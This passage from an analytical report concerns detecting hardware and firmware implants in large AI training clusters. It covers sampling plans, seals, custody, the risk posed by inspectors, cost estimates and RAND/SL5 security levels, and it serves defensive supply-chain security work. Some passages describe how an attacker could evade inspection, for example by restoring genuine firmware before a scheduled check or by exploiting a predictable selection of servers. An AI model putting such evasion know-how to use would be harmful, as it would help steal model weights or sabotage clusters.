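The gain from sampling by shipment depends on how many of a shipment's servers the attacker altered. Suppose a cluster arrives in 250 shipments of 50 servers each, and the inspection method never misses an implant. If the attacker altered all 50 servers in one shipment, inspecting one server from each shipment is certain to find the attack, while inspecting 250 servers chosen at random has a 64% chance. If the attacker altered only ten of the 50, the chances are 20% and about 18%. Sampling by shipment is still worth doing because it requires no extra inspections, but a small sample will probably miss an attacker who alters only a few servers in a shipment.

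One server belongs to several lots, because its motherboard, GPU tray and network adapters may come from different factories, and each batch of BMC chips has its own history. The owner needs these lot numbers from the manufacturer, ideally as a condition of the purchase. FitzPatrick relays advice on Securing Hardware that a buyer who has never asked its vendors about their supply-chain controls will not solve its problems by tearing down a few motherboards.

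Repair history is the other useful record, because a server sent back to the manufacturer for a month was outside the owner's control for that time. Suppose 500 servers have been away for repair, ten servers carry implants, and the owner can carry out 1,000 perfect inspections. The owner could inspect all 500 repaired servers and 500 others chosen at random.

- If the attacker used the repair shop, this plan is certain to catch the implants, while 1,000 random inspections would catch one with a probability of 57%.
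- If the attacker used another route, the plan has only a 35% chance, and 1,000 random inspections would again have 57%.

The decision depends on how likely an attack through the repair shop is. Splitting the inspections seems sensible unless the owner has a good reason to trust the repairer, but an owner should never use all of them on servers that look suspicious.

### Keeping the selection unpredictable

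The formulas also assume that the attacker doesn't know which servers the inspectors will choose. If the manufacturer picks the boards for inspection, or the owner always opens the first server in each shipment, an attacker can leave those machines without implants.

Arms-control researchers assume a dishonest host in their proposals for inspecting AI chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers and that the data centre's operator then provide access to them. Visits should often come at short notice and at random times. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adds that the inspector should first confirm that the chip's serial number matches the one requested, since a host could otherwise present a clean substitute. The inspection can happen on site, which may be cheaper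 if one building holds several of the chosen chips, or at a neutral site, since AI chips usually sit in servers that are easy to remove.

An owner inspecting its own cluster is in a better position because the operator is not the suspect. But one dishonest technician with a day's warning could swap a server or a board. The owner should therefore draw the sample only after delivery, using serial numbers from its purchase records, and keep the list off the cluster's systems until the inspectors are at the rack.

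An intruder who reads the maintenance calendar could also remove an implant remotely before the inspection. According to NVIDIA's August 2026 guide, installing new firmware takes about 24 minutes for the DGX B300's host BMC and 9 minutes for its boot firmware. An administrator who takes a server out of service an hour before the inspection to let its jobs finish may therefore give an intruder enough time to put the genuine firmware back. Cutting the power first is safer, but some work will have to restart from its last saved state. If that would lose too much work, the owner can instead cut the server's network connections at the switch, although an implant programmed to restore the original firmware by itself could still do so.

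### Do more inspections cure a blind spot?

One objection to this arithmetic is that a method's blind spots are the same in every server. If a photograph cannot distinguish a substituted BMC from a genuine one, photographing 12,500 servers will not reveal the substitution.

This objection is largely right, and the formulas can easily mislead because they treat each miss as independent. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to have used a kind of implant the method always catches or a kind it never catches. The average sensitivity is 0.5. With 625 seeded servers, the table above gives a 95% chance of detection from 119 inspections. The true chance is just under 50%, and inspecting the whole cluster would not raise it above 50%.

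If photographs can show only half of the implants and X-rays would catch half of the rest, using both methods raises the ceiling on detection from 50% to 75%. After about the first hundred inspections against seeding, the owner should therefore spend the next hour examining a few boards more deeply rather than photographing more.

Inspecting more servers helps when misses are accidental, because errors such as a slipped clip, a shadow from a lamp or a tired inspector's oversight vary from one server to the next. Attackers also leave traces, such as the flux around the flash chip in one of the counterfeit Cisco switches. Someone who alters hundreds of boards by hand will probably do a bad job on some of them, so inspecting a large sample may reveal a badly altered board even if a perfectly altered one would pass.

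No practical inspection plan can be relied on to find implants in a small number of targeted servers. If ten of 12,500 boards have been altered, deep examination of three boards will almost certainly miss them, and a shallow inspection of every board will find only implants that the shallow method can detect. The best compromise is probably to use shallow methods on as many servers as possible and reserve deep examination for servers that show anything odd, servers that have been repaired, and a few chosen at random.

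### Changes after the inspection

An inspection shows a server's state only on the day it is done. The version numbers of NVIDIA's firmware packages for the DGX B300 suggest a new release in both July and August 2026, so a flash dump taken in July may be out of date by September.

The owner changes this firmware over the same channels that an intruder would use. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, an administrator can update the components through the BMC's network interface or from the host's operating system, and can update several servers at once by giving the update program a file that lists them. Anyone who steals an administrator's credentials and can get past the signature checks, as Binarly did on Supermicro boards, could alter many freshly inspected servers in an afternoon.

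Inspection can change what a server runs. On the DGX B300, new firmware for the CPLDs and the security chips takes effect only when someone unplugs all the power supplies and reconnects them. A technician who pulls the power cords to read the flash therefore activates any pending update to these chips. A flash programmer probably can't read them, so the owner should at least save the list of firmware versions before and after the visit and ask about any difference.

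How quickly re-inspection finds a new implant depends on how often the team inspects each server. At 125 servers a month, inspecting the whole cluster takes more than eight years, which is longer than most owners would keep the servers. To open every server once a year, the team has to inspect 50 each working day. An implant installed at a random moment would then go undetected for six months on average if the method is perfect, or 18 months at s = 0.5.

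If the yearly inspections follow a fixed order, an attacker who knows it can implant a server the day after its inspection and have a full year before the next one. Choosing servers at random removes that advantage, but leaves some unopened for much longer than a year unless the owner also sets a maximum interval.

Events that justify an inspection outside the schedule include a repair, a move to another building, a broken seal, and an unexplained outage or failed update.

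### Replacement parts, seals and custody

Clusters of this size constantly need spare parts. The example cluster has 150,000 power supplies, 12 per server, each with its own firmware. If 1% fail in a year, technicians install 1,500 new ones in servers that may already have passed inspection. Replacing a motherboard or a GPU tray matters more because it invalidates most of the earlier inspection.

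The simplest protection is to buy spares with the original order, inspect a sample of them, and keep them in a locked store. A part ordered urgently for one named server gives an attacker the same opportunity as any other targeted shipment. After each repair, the owner also needs a new platform certificate from the supplier, or the electronic inventory that NIST demonstrates will show a mismatch for a legitimate replacement.

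Seals can keep an inspection's findings valid for longer. When the inspectors close the lid, they put a numbered seal across it, photograph the seal and store the number away from the cluster. If the seal is intact a year later, probably nobody has changed the board, and the team may only need to read the flash again. The seals on a delivery are much weaker evidence, since NSA staff carefully resealed the boxes they opened. A seal that the owner chose and applied after delivery is harder to fake, because the attacker could not prepare a copy in advance.

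Seals do not reveal updates made over the network. Someone also has to check them, and if a technician breaks one for a routine repair and replaces it without recording the change, all the other seals soon become meaningless.

Cameras cover some of this gap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that video surveillance is already standard in many data centres and could supplement inspections, as could seals. But it argues that on-site inspections can only be so thorough, and favours chips that resist tampering, which would reduce the need to trust everyone who has physical access.

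### The access that inspectors gain

Inspectors work inside an open server with the power off, using a flash programmer that can write to the chip as well as read it. Few other employees have such a good opportunity to install an implant, and the custody record would show a legitimate reason for their visit.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, sets out protections meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, with budgets of up to $1 billion for a single operation. It calls for physical inspection and tamper detection of components. Under the draft, only people with the highest of five vetting levels may enter areas that hold protected models unescorted, and nobody may work there alone (two-person integrity). The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without a government's help.

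Under two-person working, one inspector handles the programmer while the other watches and signs the record. The pairings should vary. A different team, with its own equipment, can later re-read a random sample of the inspected servers, which would catch an inspector who wrote to a chip after saving a clean dump. The owner should remove the drives before the inspectors arrive, since the drives may hold keys or parts of a model that the inspectors don't need.

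A bigger inspection programme needs more inspectors, so more people could do harm. Opening 50 servers a day might take dozens of technicians, and vetting them all to the standard's highest level would be slow. An owner who cannot find enough trustworthy inspectors is better off opening fewer servers.

Stronger hardware protection will make inspection harder. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for the parts of AI chips where data is unencrypted, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes that chips respond to tampering by protecting the information inside. A chip that erases its keys when an attacker opens it would also erase them when an inspector does. The owner would have to agree with the manufacturer in advance on how to open such a server and return it to service.

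## What inspection costs and what else the money could buy

Sellers publish prices for GPU servers, rented GPU time and some inspection tools. The labour, breakage and X-ray rates below are assumptions, which an owner with better figures can replace.

### The price of the cluster and of an idle GPU

Exxact, which sells GPU servers, lists an eight-GPU server with NVIDIA B300 chips at $413,237, including a three-year warranty. At that price, the example cluster's 12,500 servers cost about $5.17 billion. Exxact lists a similar server with the older B200 chips at $335,087.50, or about $4.19 billion for 12,500. A buyer of this size would probably get a discount, but these totals leave out network switches, cabling and the building. The percentages below use $5.17 billion.

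DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* advertises a server of this type for rent from $40,228 a month, or about $6.90 per GPU per hour. This is a high estimate of what an owner loses when a GPU sits idle, because the rent has to cover power, housing and profit. Spreading Exxact's price for the B300 server over four years gives a low estimate of about $1.50.

Taking every server out of service for four hours loses 400,000 GPU-hours. Those hours are worth about $2.8 million at the rental price and about $0.6 million at the low estimate. If the team inspects the servers while electricians are still connecting the power, this cost is close to zero.

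If removing one server for inspection stops a training job on 10,000 GPUs for ten minutes, the job loses about 1,670 GPU-hours, compared with 32 for the server itself. Inspection of servers in use should therefore wait for a planned break between jobs.

### Reading 20 chips in every server

The first programme reads 20 flash chips in each server on arrival. These would include the chips for both BMCs, the host's boot firmware, the GPUs and some of the network adapters. At five minutes per chip, this work alone takes about 20,800 hours across the cluster. Reading a 32 MiB chip twice takes about half a minute, so most of the five minutes is spent attaching the clip, checking the hashes and writing the record.

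| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chips | 100 minutes per server, two people at $100 an hour each | $4.2 million |
| Opening and reassembly | 80 minutes per server, the same two people | $3.3 million |
| Idle GPUs | Four hours per server, including an hour of tests after reassembly, at $6.90 per GPU-hour | $2.8 million |
| Breakage | One server in 200, with a repair costing $40,000 | $2.5 million |
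| Preparing golden images and comparison software | Four analysts for a year at $250,000 each | $1.0 million |
| Investigating alarms | 1% of 250,000 dumps, one hour each at $150 | $0.4 million |
| Equipment | 40 sets of programmer, clips and laptop at $3,000 | $0.1 million |
| **Total** | | **$14.3 million** |

The total is about 0.28% of the purchase price, or the price of 35 servers. The work takes 75,000 person-hours, or about 42 people working for a year. DediProg's $350 programmer is such a small part of the budget that buying a cheaper one would be a false economy.

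Labour and breakage are the most important uncertainties. The total rises to $21.8 million if either vetted technicians cost $200 an hour or the team damages one server in 50 instead of one in 200. A trial on 50 servers would give a better estimate of the time per server, but it would be too small to measure breakage well.

Liquid cooling adds work to an inspection. Supermicro sells one eight-GPU B200 server only as part of a complete liquid-cooled rack, so a team that wants to open it on arrival may have to disconnect the coolant first and check for leaks afterwards. If these steps take two people an extra hour per server and keep the GPUs idle for that hour, the programme costs another $3.2 million. Inspecting the servers before the manufacturer installs them in the rack would be cheaper.

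Losing the warranty could cost more than everything else in the budget. If hardware failures cost 2% of the purchase price each year, three years of cover would be worth about $310 million, more than 20 times the cost of the inspection. The programme would make no financial sense if the manufacturer could refuse claims because someone had removed a cooler or desoldered a chip. The table therefore assumes that the owner has written permission to open the servers, preferably in the purchase contract.

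A smaller version covers only four chips, one for each of the two BMCs and two for the host's boot firmware. The GPU coolers can stay on, so two people might need an hour per server, with the GPUs idle for two hours and one server in 1,000 damaged by the team. With half as many analysts as well, the total cost would fall to about $5 million, or 0.1% of the purchase price.

The four-chip version is probably the better first purchase. iLOBleed was in a BMC's flash, and LoJax and MoonBounce were in the flash that holds the host's boot firmware. Reading the other 16 chips would cost about $9 million more, and nobody has publicly documented an implant in one of them on a server. An attacker who expects the owner to read only four chips could put an implant in another, so it is sensible to read all 20 in a random sample of servers.

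### Photographing and X-raying a sample

The second programme strips 125 servers, five from each of the 25 production lots in the earlier example. The team reads 20 chips in each, photographs both sides of the motherboard and X-rays it. Per server, the assumptions are:

- two people for eight hours, at $1,600
- two days out of service, at about $2,650
- one damaged server in 25, at $40,000 each, or $1,600 on average
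- half an hour on an X-ray machine at $500 an hour, or $250

This comes to about $6,100 per server, or $760,000 for the sample. Two engineers for six months and some camera equipment bring the total to about $1 million.

At the same rate, stripping all 12,500 servers would cost about $76 million, or 1.5% of the purchase price. X-ray time would account for only $3.1 million of this, and investigating the 1,250 false alarms calculated earlier, at an hour and $150 each, would add less than $200,000, so faster scanners and better software wouldn't save much. Most of the cost comes from removing motherboards from working servers, so the best way to save money is to photograph and X-ray each board at the factory, before anyone installs it.

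### Taking a few servers apart completely

In a post on Securing Hardware, FitzPatrick says he expects a thorough analysis to cost "6, maybe 7 figures". He gives no breakdown, but a rough calculation also gives a six-figure sum. If a specialist spent eight hours on each of the 76 presumed-active parts that d'Antoine's team counted on a motherboard, and 15 minutes on each of 1,000 passive parts, the work would take about 860 hours. At $300 an hour, that comes to about $257,000, before any laboratory fees.

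Analyzing three servers at $100,000 to $1 million each costs $0.3 million to $3 million. The laboratory also destroys the boards. Writing off three whole servers would add $1.2 million, though replacing only the boards would cost less.

| Programme | Servers opened | Cost | Share of purchase price | Best suited to finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 20 chips in every server | 12,500 | $14.3 million | 0.28% | Altered firmware in those chips, even in a single server |
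| Read four chips in every server | 12,500 | $5 million | 0.1% | The same, in the BMCs and the host's boot firmware |
| Read, photograph and X-ray a sample | 125 | $1 million | 0.02% | Parts added to a whole production lot |
| Take a few servers apart | 3 | $1.5 million to $4.2 million | 0.03% to 0.08% | Substituted chips in every server of a model |

Even the most expensive of these programmes costs less than one-third of one per cent of the price of the servers, so cost is not a good reason for the owner of such a cluster to reject any of them. A better objection is that the same money and scarce specialists might do more good elsewhere.

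### FitzPatrick's argument for spending the money elsewhere

FitzPatrick thinks that for most organisations, searching production equipment for hardware implants is "a misallocation of attention". His argument has several premises, which do not apply equally to all three programmes.

**An ordinary buyer is probably not a target.** Even if every motherboard from one brand carried a secret device, FitzPatrick thinks the attacker would be unlikely to use it against a particular customer. This argument is convincing for a hospital or an ordinary company, but because it depends on who the buyer is, it gives little reassurance to the owner of a very large AI cluster.

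**Easier attacks exist.** FitzPatrick asks why anyone would choose a hardware attack when there are so many easier ways in through software and firmware. The measurements of exposed BMCs support him, since an attacker who can log in with a factory-set password doesn't need a hardware implant. An owner should change those passwords and separate the management network before paying for X-ray inspection. But firmware is one of the easier routes he mentions, and a flash read-out can find altered firmware. His premise is therefore an argument against board inspection but, to some extent, for reading the flash.

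There are still no published indicators of compromise for a hardware implant in a server, so, as FitzPatrick argues, an expert who looks at a board might notice something odd but cannot reach a firm conclusion. The lack of indicators is much less of a problem for firmware, because comparing a dump with a golden image reveals even a change that nobody has seen before.

Without an indicator, the laboratory has to examine every component. FitzPatrick warns that a cheap, non-destructive assessment is not thorough, and that only a handful of people and companies can do the work properly. This is a good reason to distrust a firm that offers to certify a server as clean for a few thousand dollars. A partial inspection can still be worth buying if the owner doesn't mistake it for a thorough one.

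FitzPatrick passes on the advice that a few teardowns can't replace asking vendors about supply-chain security. That is right about interdiction but too pessimistic about seeding, because even one careful teardown has a good chance of finding an implant that every board carries.

FitzPatrick would rather spend the money on a plan for responding to published indicators of compromise and on security criteria for accepting the next generation of hardware. Such a plan makes flash read-out more attractive than he suggests, because the owner can keep the dumps and search them later. Dumps of 20 chips of 32 MiB from each of 12,500 servers take up about 8 TB, which fits on one large hard drive. If someone published the code of a new implant next year, the owner could search all the dumps in a day without opening a server. Photographs of the 125 stripped boards could also be kept and checked against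 later findings.

He also makes an exception for organisations that run critical infrastructure and already have a well-funded security programme, which he says "might benefit from taking a closer look". He adds that everyone should include hardware attacks in their threat model, whether or not they pay for an inspection.

### A developer whose model weights attract states

A company that trains leading AI models may well fit that exception. Its model weights are valuable to a foreign state, so the first premise fails. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations in which the equivalent of 1,000 experts spend years on one target. A hardware implant would take only a small part of such an attacker's budget.

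The second premise weakens as the company's other defences improve. RAND, an American research organisation, studied how to prevent the theft of model weights, partly by interviewing security experts. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), it warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. If a developer has closed the easy network routes, an attacker has more reason to try the supply chain.

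*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists hardware supply-chain attacks among the neglected techniques for attacking AI data centres. According to IAPS, the most urgent gaps include those that need a state's capabilities and those where responsibility is spread across several vendors. Both apply to server implants. A cluster's owner can easily assume that the server manufacturer checks the boards, while the manufacturer assumes that its contractors do.

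RAND also partly supports FitzPatrick. It generally recommends that organisations have mature versions of the measures at one security level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. A developer whose staff can still copy the weights to an ordinary server should fix that first. But a developer that needs high security within a few years may have to start early on measures with long lead times. Server contracts are probably one of these, since a buyer cannot add terms to a contract it has already signed.

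For a developer that has dealt with the basics, a reasonable package is to read four chips in every server, strip a sample of 125 servers and take three apart. This costs roughly $8 million to $10 million, or 0.15% to 0.2% of the purchase price. RAND's benchmark for its second-highest security level includes a security team of about 100 people, which would cost $25 million a year at $250,000 per person. The package costs about as much as four or five months of that team.

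### What the security-level guidance requires

RAND defines five security levels. Each includes the measures of the levels below it and is meant to stop stronger attackers. Level 5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard from March 2026 takes its name and goal from that level.

| Guidance | Requirements for hardware |
|---|---|
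| RAND, level 3 | Buy all work devices, including servers, from reputable suppliers that the organisation has reviewed |
| RAND, level 4 | Audit the source code of all hardware used on devices and validate it as secure |
| RAND, level 5 | Use hardware developed internally or by an extremely reliable source, formally verify key components, and inspect devices routinely and rigorously |
| Draft level 5 standard | Test a sample of AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) before accepting delivery, and physically inspect critical components before first use and periodically afterwards |

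The level 3 requirement is cheap but imprecise. RAND suggests avoiding companies that have been accused of espionage or of undermining security. An owner who followed this literally might drop Supermicro because of Bloomberg's poorly supported story, and would still have no protection against someone who intercepts a trusted supplier's shipment.

At level 4, RAND calls network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap". They account for 18 of the 62 devices with their own firmware in the DGX B300's list. Reading their flash can show whether the firmware matches the vendor's release, but it can't replace an audit of the source code, which requires the vendor's cooperation.

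The draft standard has two checks that are easy to confuse. In one, the owner tests sample accelerators to confirm that memory isolation blocks access from the host, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests are a good way to find out whether the security features work, but they would miss an implant that left those features intact.

Physical inspection comes closer to a search for implants. Thiergart and colleagues suggest X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests for this, but they do not set a sample size or a schedule. The draft's general rule leaves such values to each organisation. An owner that classed the motherboard as critical could therefore comply by stripping either 125 servers for $1 million or all 12,500 for $76 million. A future version should at least require the owner to report how many servers it inspected and how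 often its team found test implants.

RAND judged level 5 unachievable in 2024 and expected it to require help from national security agencies. The task force behind the draft standard wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the level 3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, inspection might still catch weaker attackers, but the threat from the most capable states would not justify its cost.

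The ideas behind a model are worth stealing as well as its weights, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies a similar scale to them. Supply-chain assurance appears at the third level. The two highest levels may require separate, compartmentalised supply chains, with some measures needing government support and years of preparation.

So far, spending on these measures is mostly voluntary. Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the problem, even though AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. NIST's draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres, SP 800-239, is also voluntary. But *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that NIST's security publications have often become part of what regulators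 expect. Owners may therefore benefit later from keeping good inspection records now.

### Comparing the alternatives by what an owner still has to trust

Every alternative to inspecting a delivered server leaves the owner trusting somebody or something.

| Alternative | What the owner gains | What the owner still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection at the factory | Cheap access to bare boards | Everyone who handles the server afterwards, and the makers of the chips |
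| Contractual access to design files | A good reference for checking boards | The manufacturer's design, and the security of the files |
| Read-out headers or removable flash | Faster, safer and more frequent read-outs | The flash chip's honesty and the connection to the processor |
| Hardware roots of trust | A check of every server at every start | The chip's design, its maker's keys and the code that does the measuring |
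| Limits on outgoing data | Protection against theft even if an implant goes unnoticed | The devices that enforce the limit |

Inspection at the factory is probably the best value for checking boards. Sending two employees for two weeks to watch the assembly of each of the 25 lots would cost the owner $400,000 in labour at $100 an hour. They can photograph and X-ray the boards before the coolers are fitted, which avoids most of the cost and risk of stripping a finished server. The owner still has to check some boards on arrival, because someone could intercept and alter them in transit. A dishonest manufacturer could also keep altered boards away from visitors.

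**Design files** cost little to provide, and a $5 billion order gives the owner leverage to demand them before signing. CISA's *Executive Order 14017 on Securing America's Supply Chains* describes an official US supply-chain review that supports work on a standard template for hardware bills of materials, for buyers to use in procurement. A standard format would make such requests easier to accept. Thiergart and colleagues also propose that the main contractor pass security requirements down to its subcontractors, because the company that solders the boards may never deal with the owner directly.

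**Read-out headers** can pay for themselves in the first inspection. If a header cuts the time per chip from five minutes to one, headers for 20 chips save two people 80 minutes each per server, or $3.3 million across the cluster. If each header adds $5 to the cost of a board, fitting 20 in every server costs $1.25 million. The savings would be larger if technicians could also leave the coolers on. Sockets for removable flash would make replacing the chips just as easy. But an attacker with a minute alone beside the server could use the same header or socket, so both should be under a seal. Neither would reveal an in-line implant or a chip that returns false data to the programmer.

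**Hardware roots of trust** cover far more than inspectors can, since they check the firmware at every start without taking the server out of service. The draft standard relies on them heavily. Under it, accelerators would accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer and would prove their identity and configuration to a remote party. A buyer has to negotiate such features while the chip is still being designed, years before delivery. The evidence also still comes from the hardware being checked, and the repeated failure of Supermicro's update checks shows that these protections depend heavily on how they are implemented.

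Current products also leave gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected environment in the server's main processor, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Vendors therefore do not promise to stop someone who can solder an implant onto a board. Roots of trust and external read-out complement each other, because an attacker who wants to alter the firmware would have to get past both the chip's own check and a read-out by an external programmer that runs none of the server's code.

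**Limits on outgoing data** make any implant that is present less useful. At level 4, RAND suggests hardware that restricts everything leaving the protected area to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. An implant would need 20 years to send out the whole model, even if it used the entire allowance. The draft standard has a similar limit and also cuts the cluster off from outside networks, which would make it hard for anyone to send commands to the implant.

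With this approach, a developer can thoroughly analyse a few dozen boundary devices, which would be impractical for 12,500 servers. RAND recommends simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. But such a tight limit suits a cluster used for training and internal research much better than one that serves millions of customers. It also does nothing against sabotage, because an implant with preset instructions could still corrupt a training run or destroy data without sending anything out. A developer that fears sabotage as much as theft therefore has more reason to pay for inspection.
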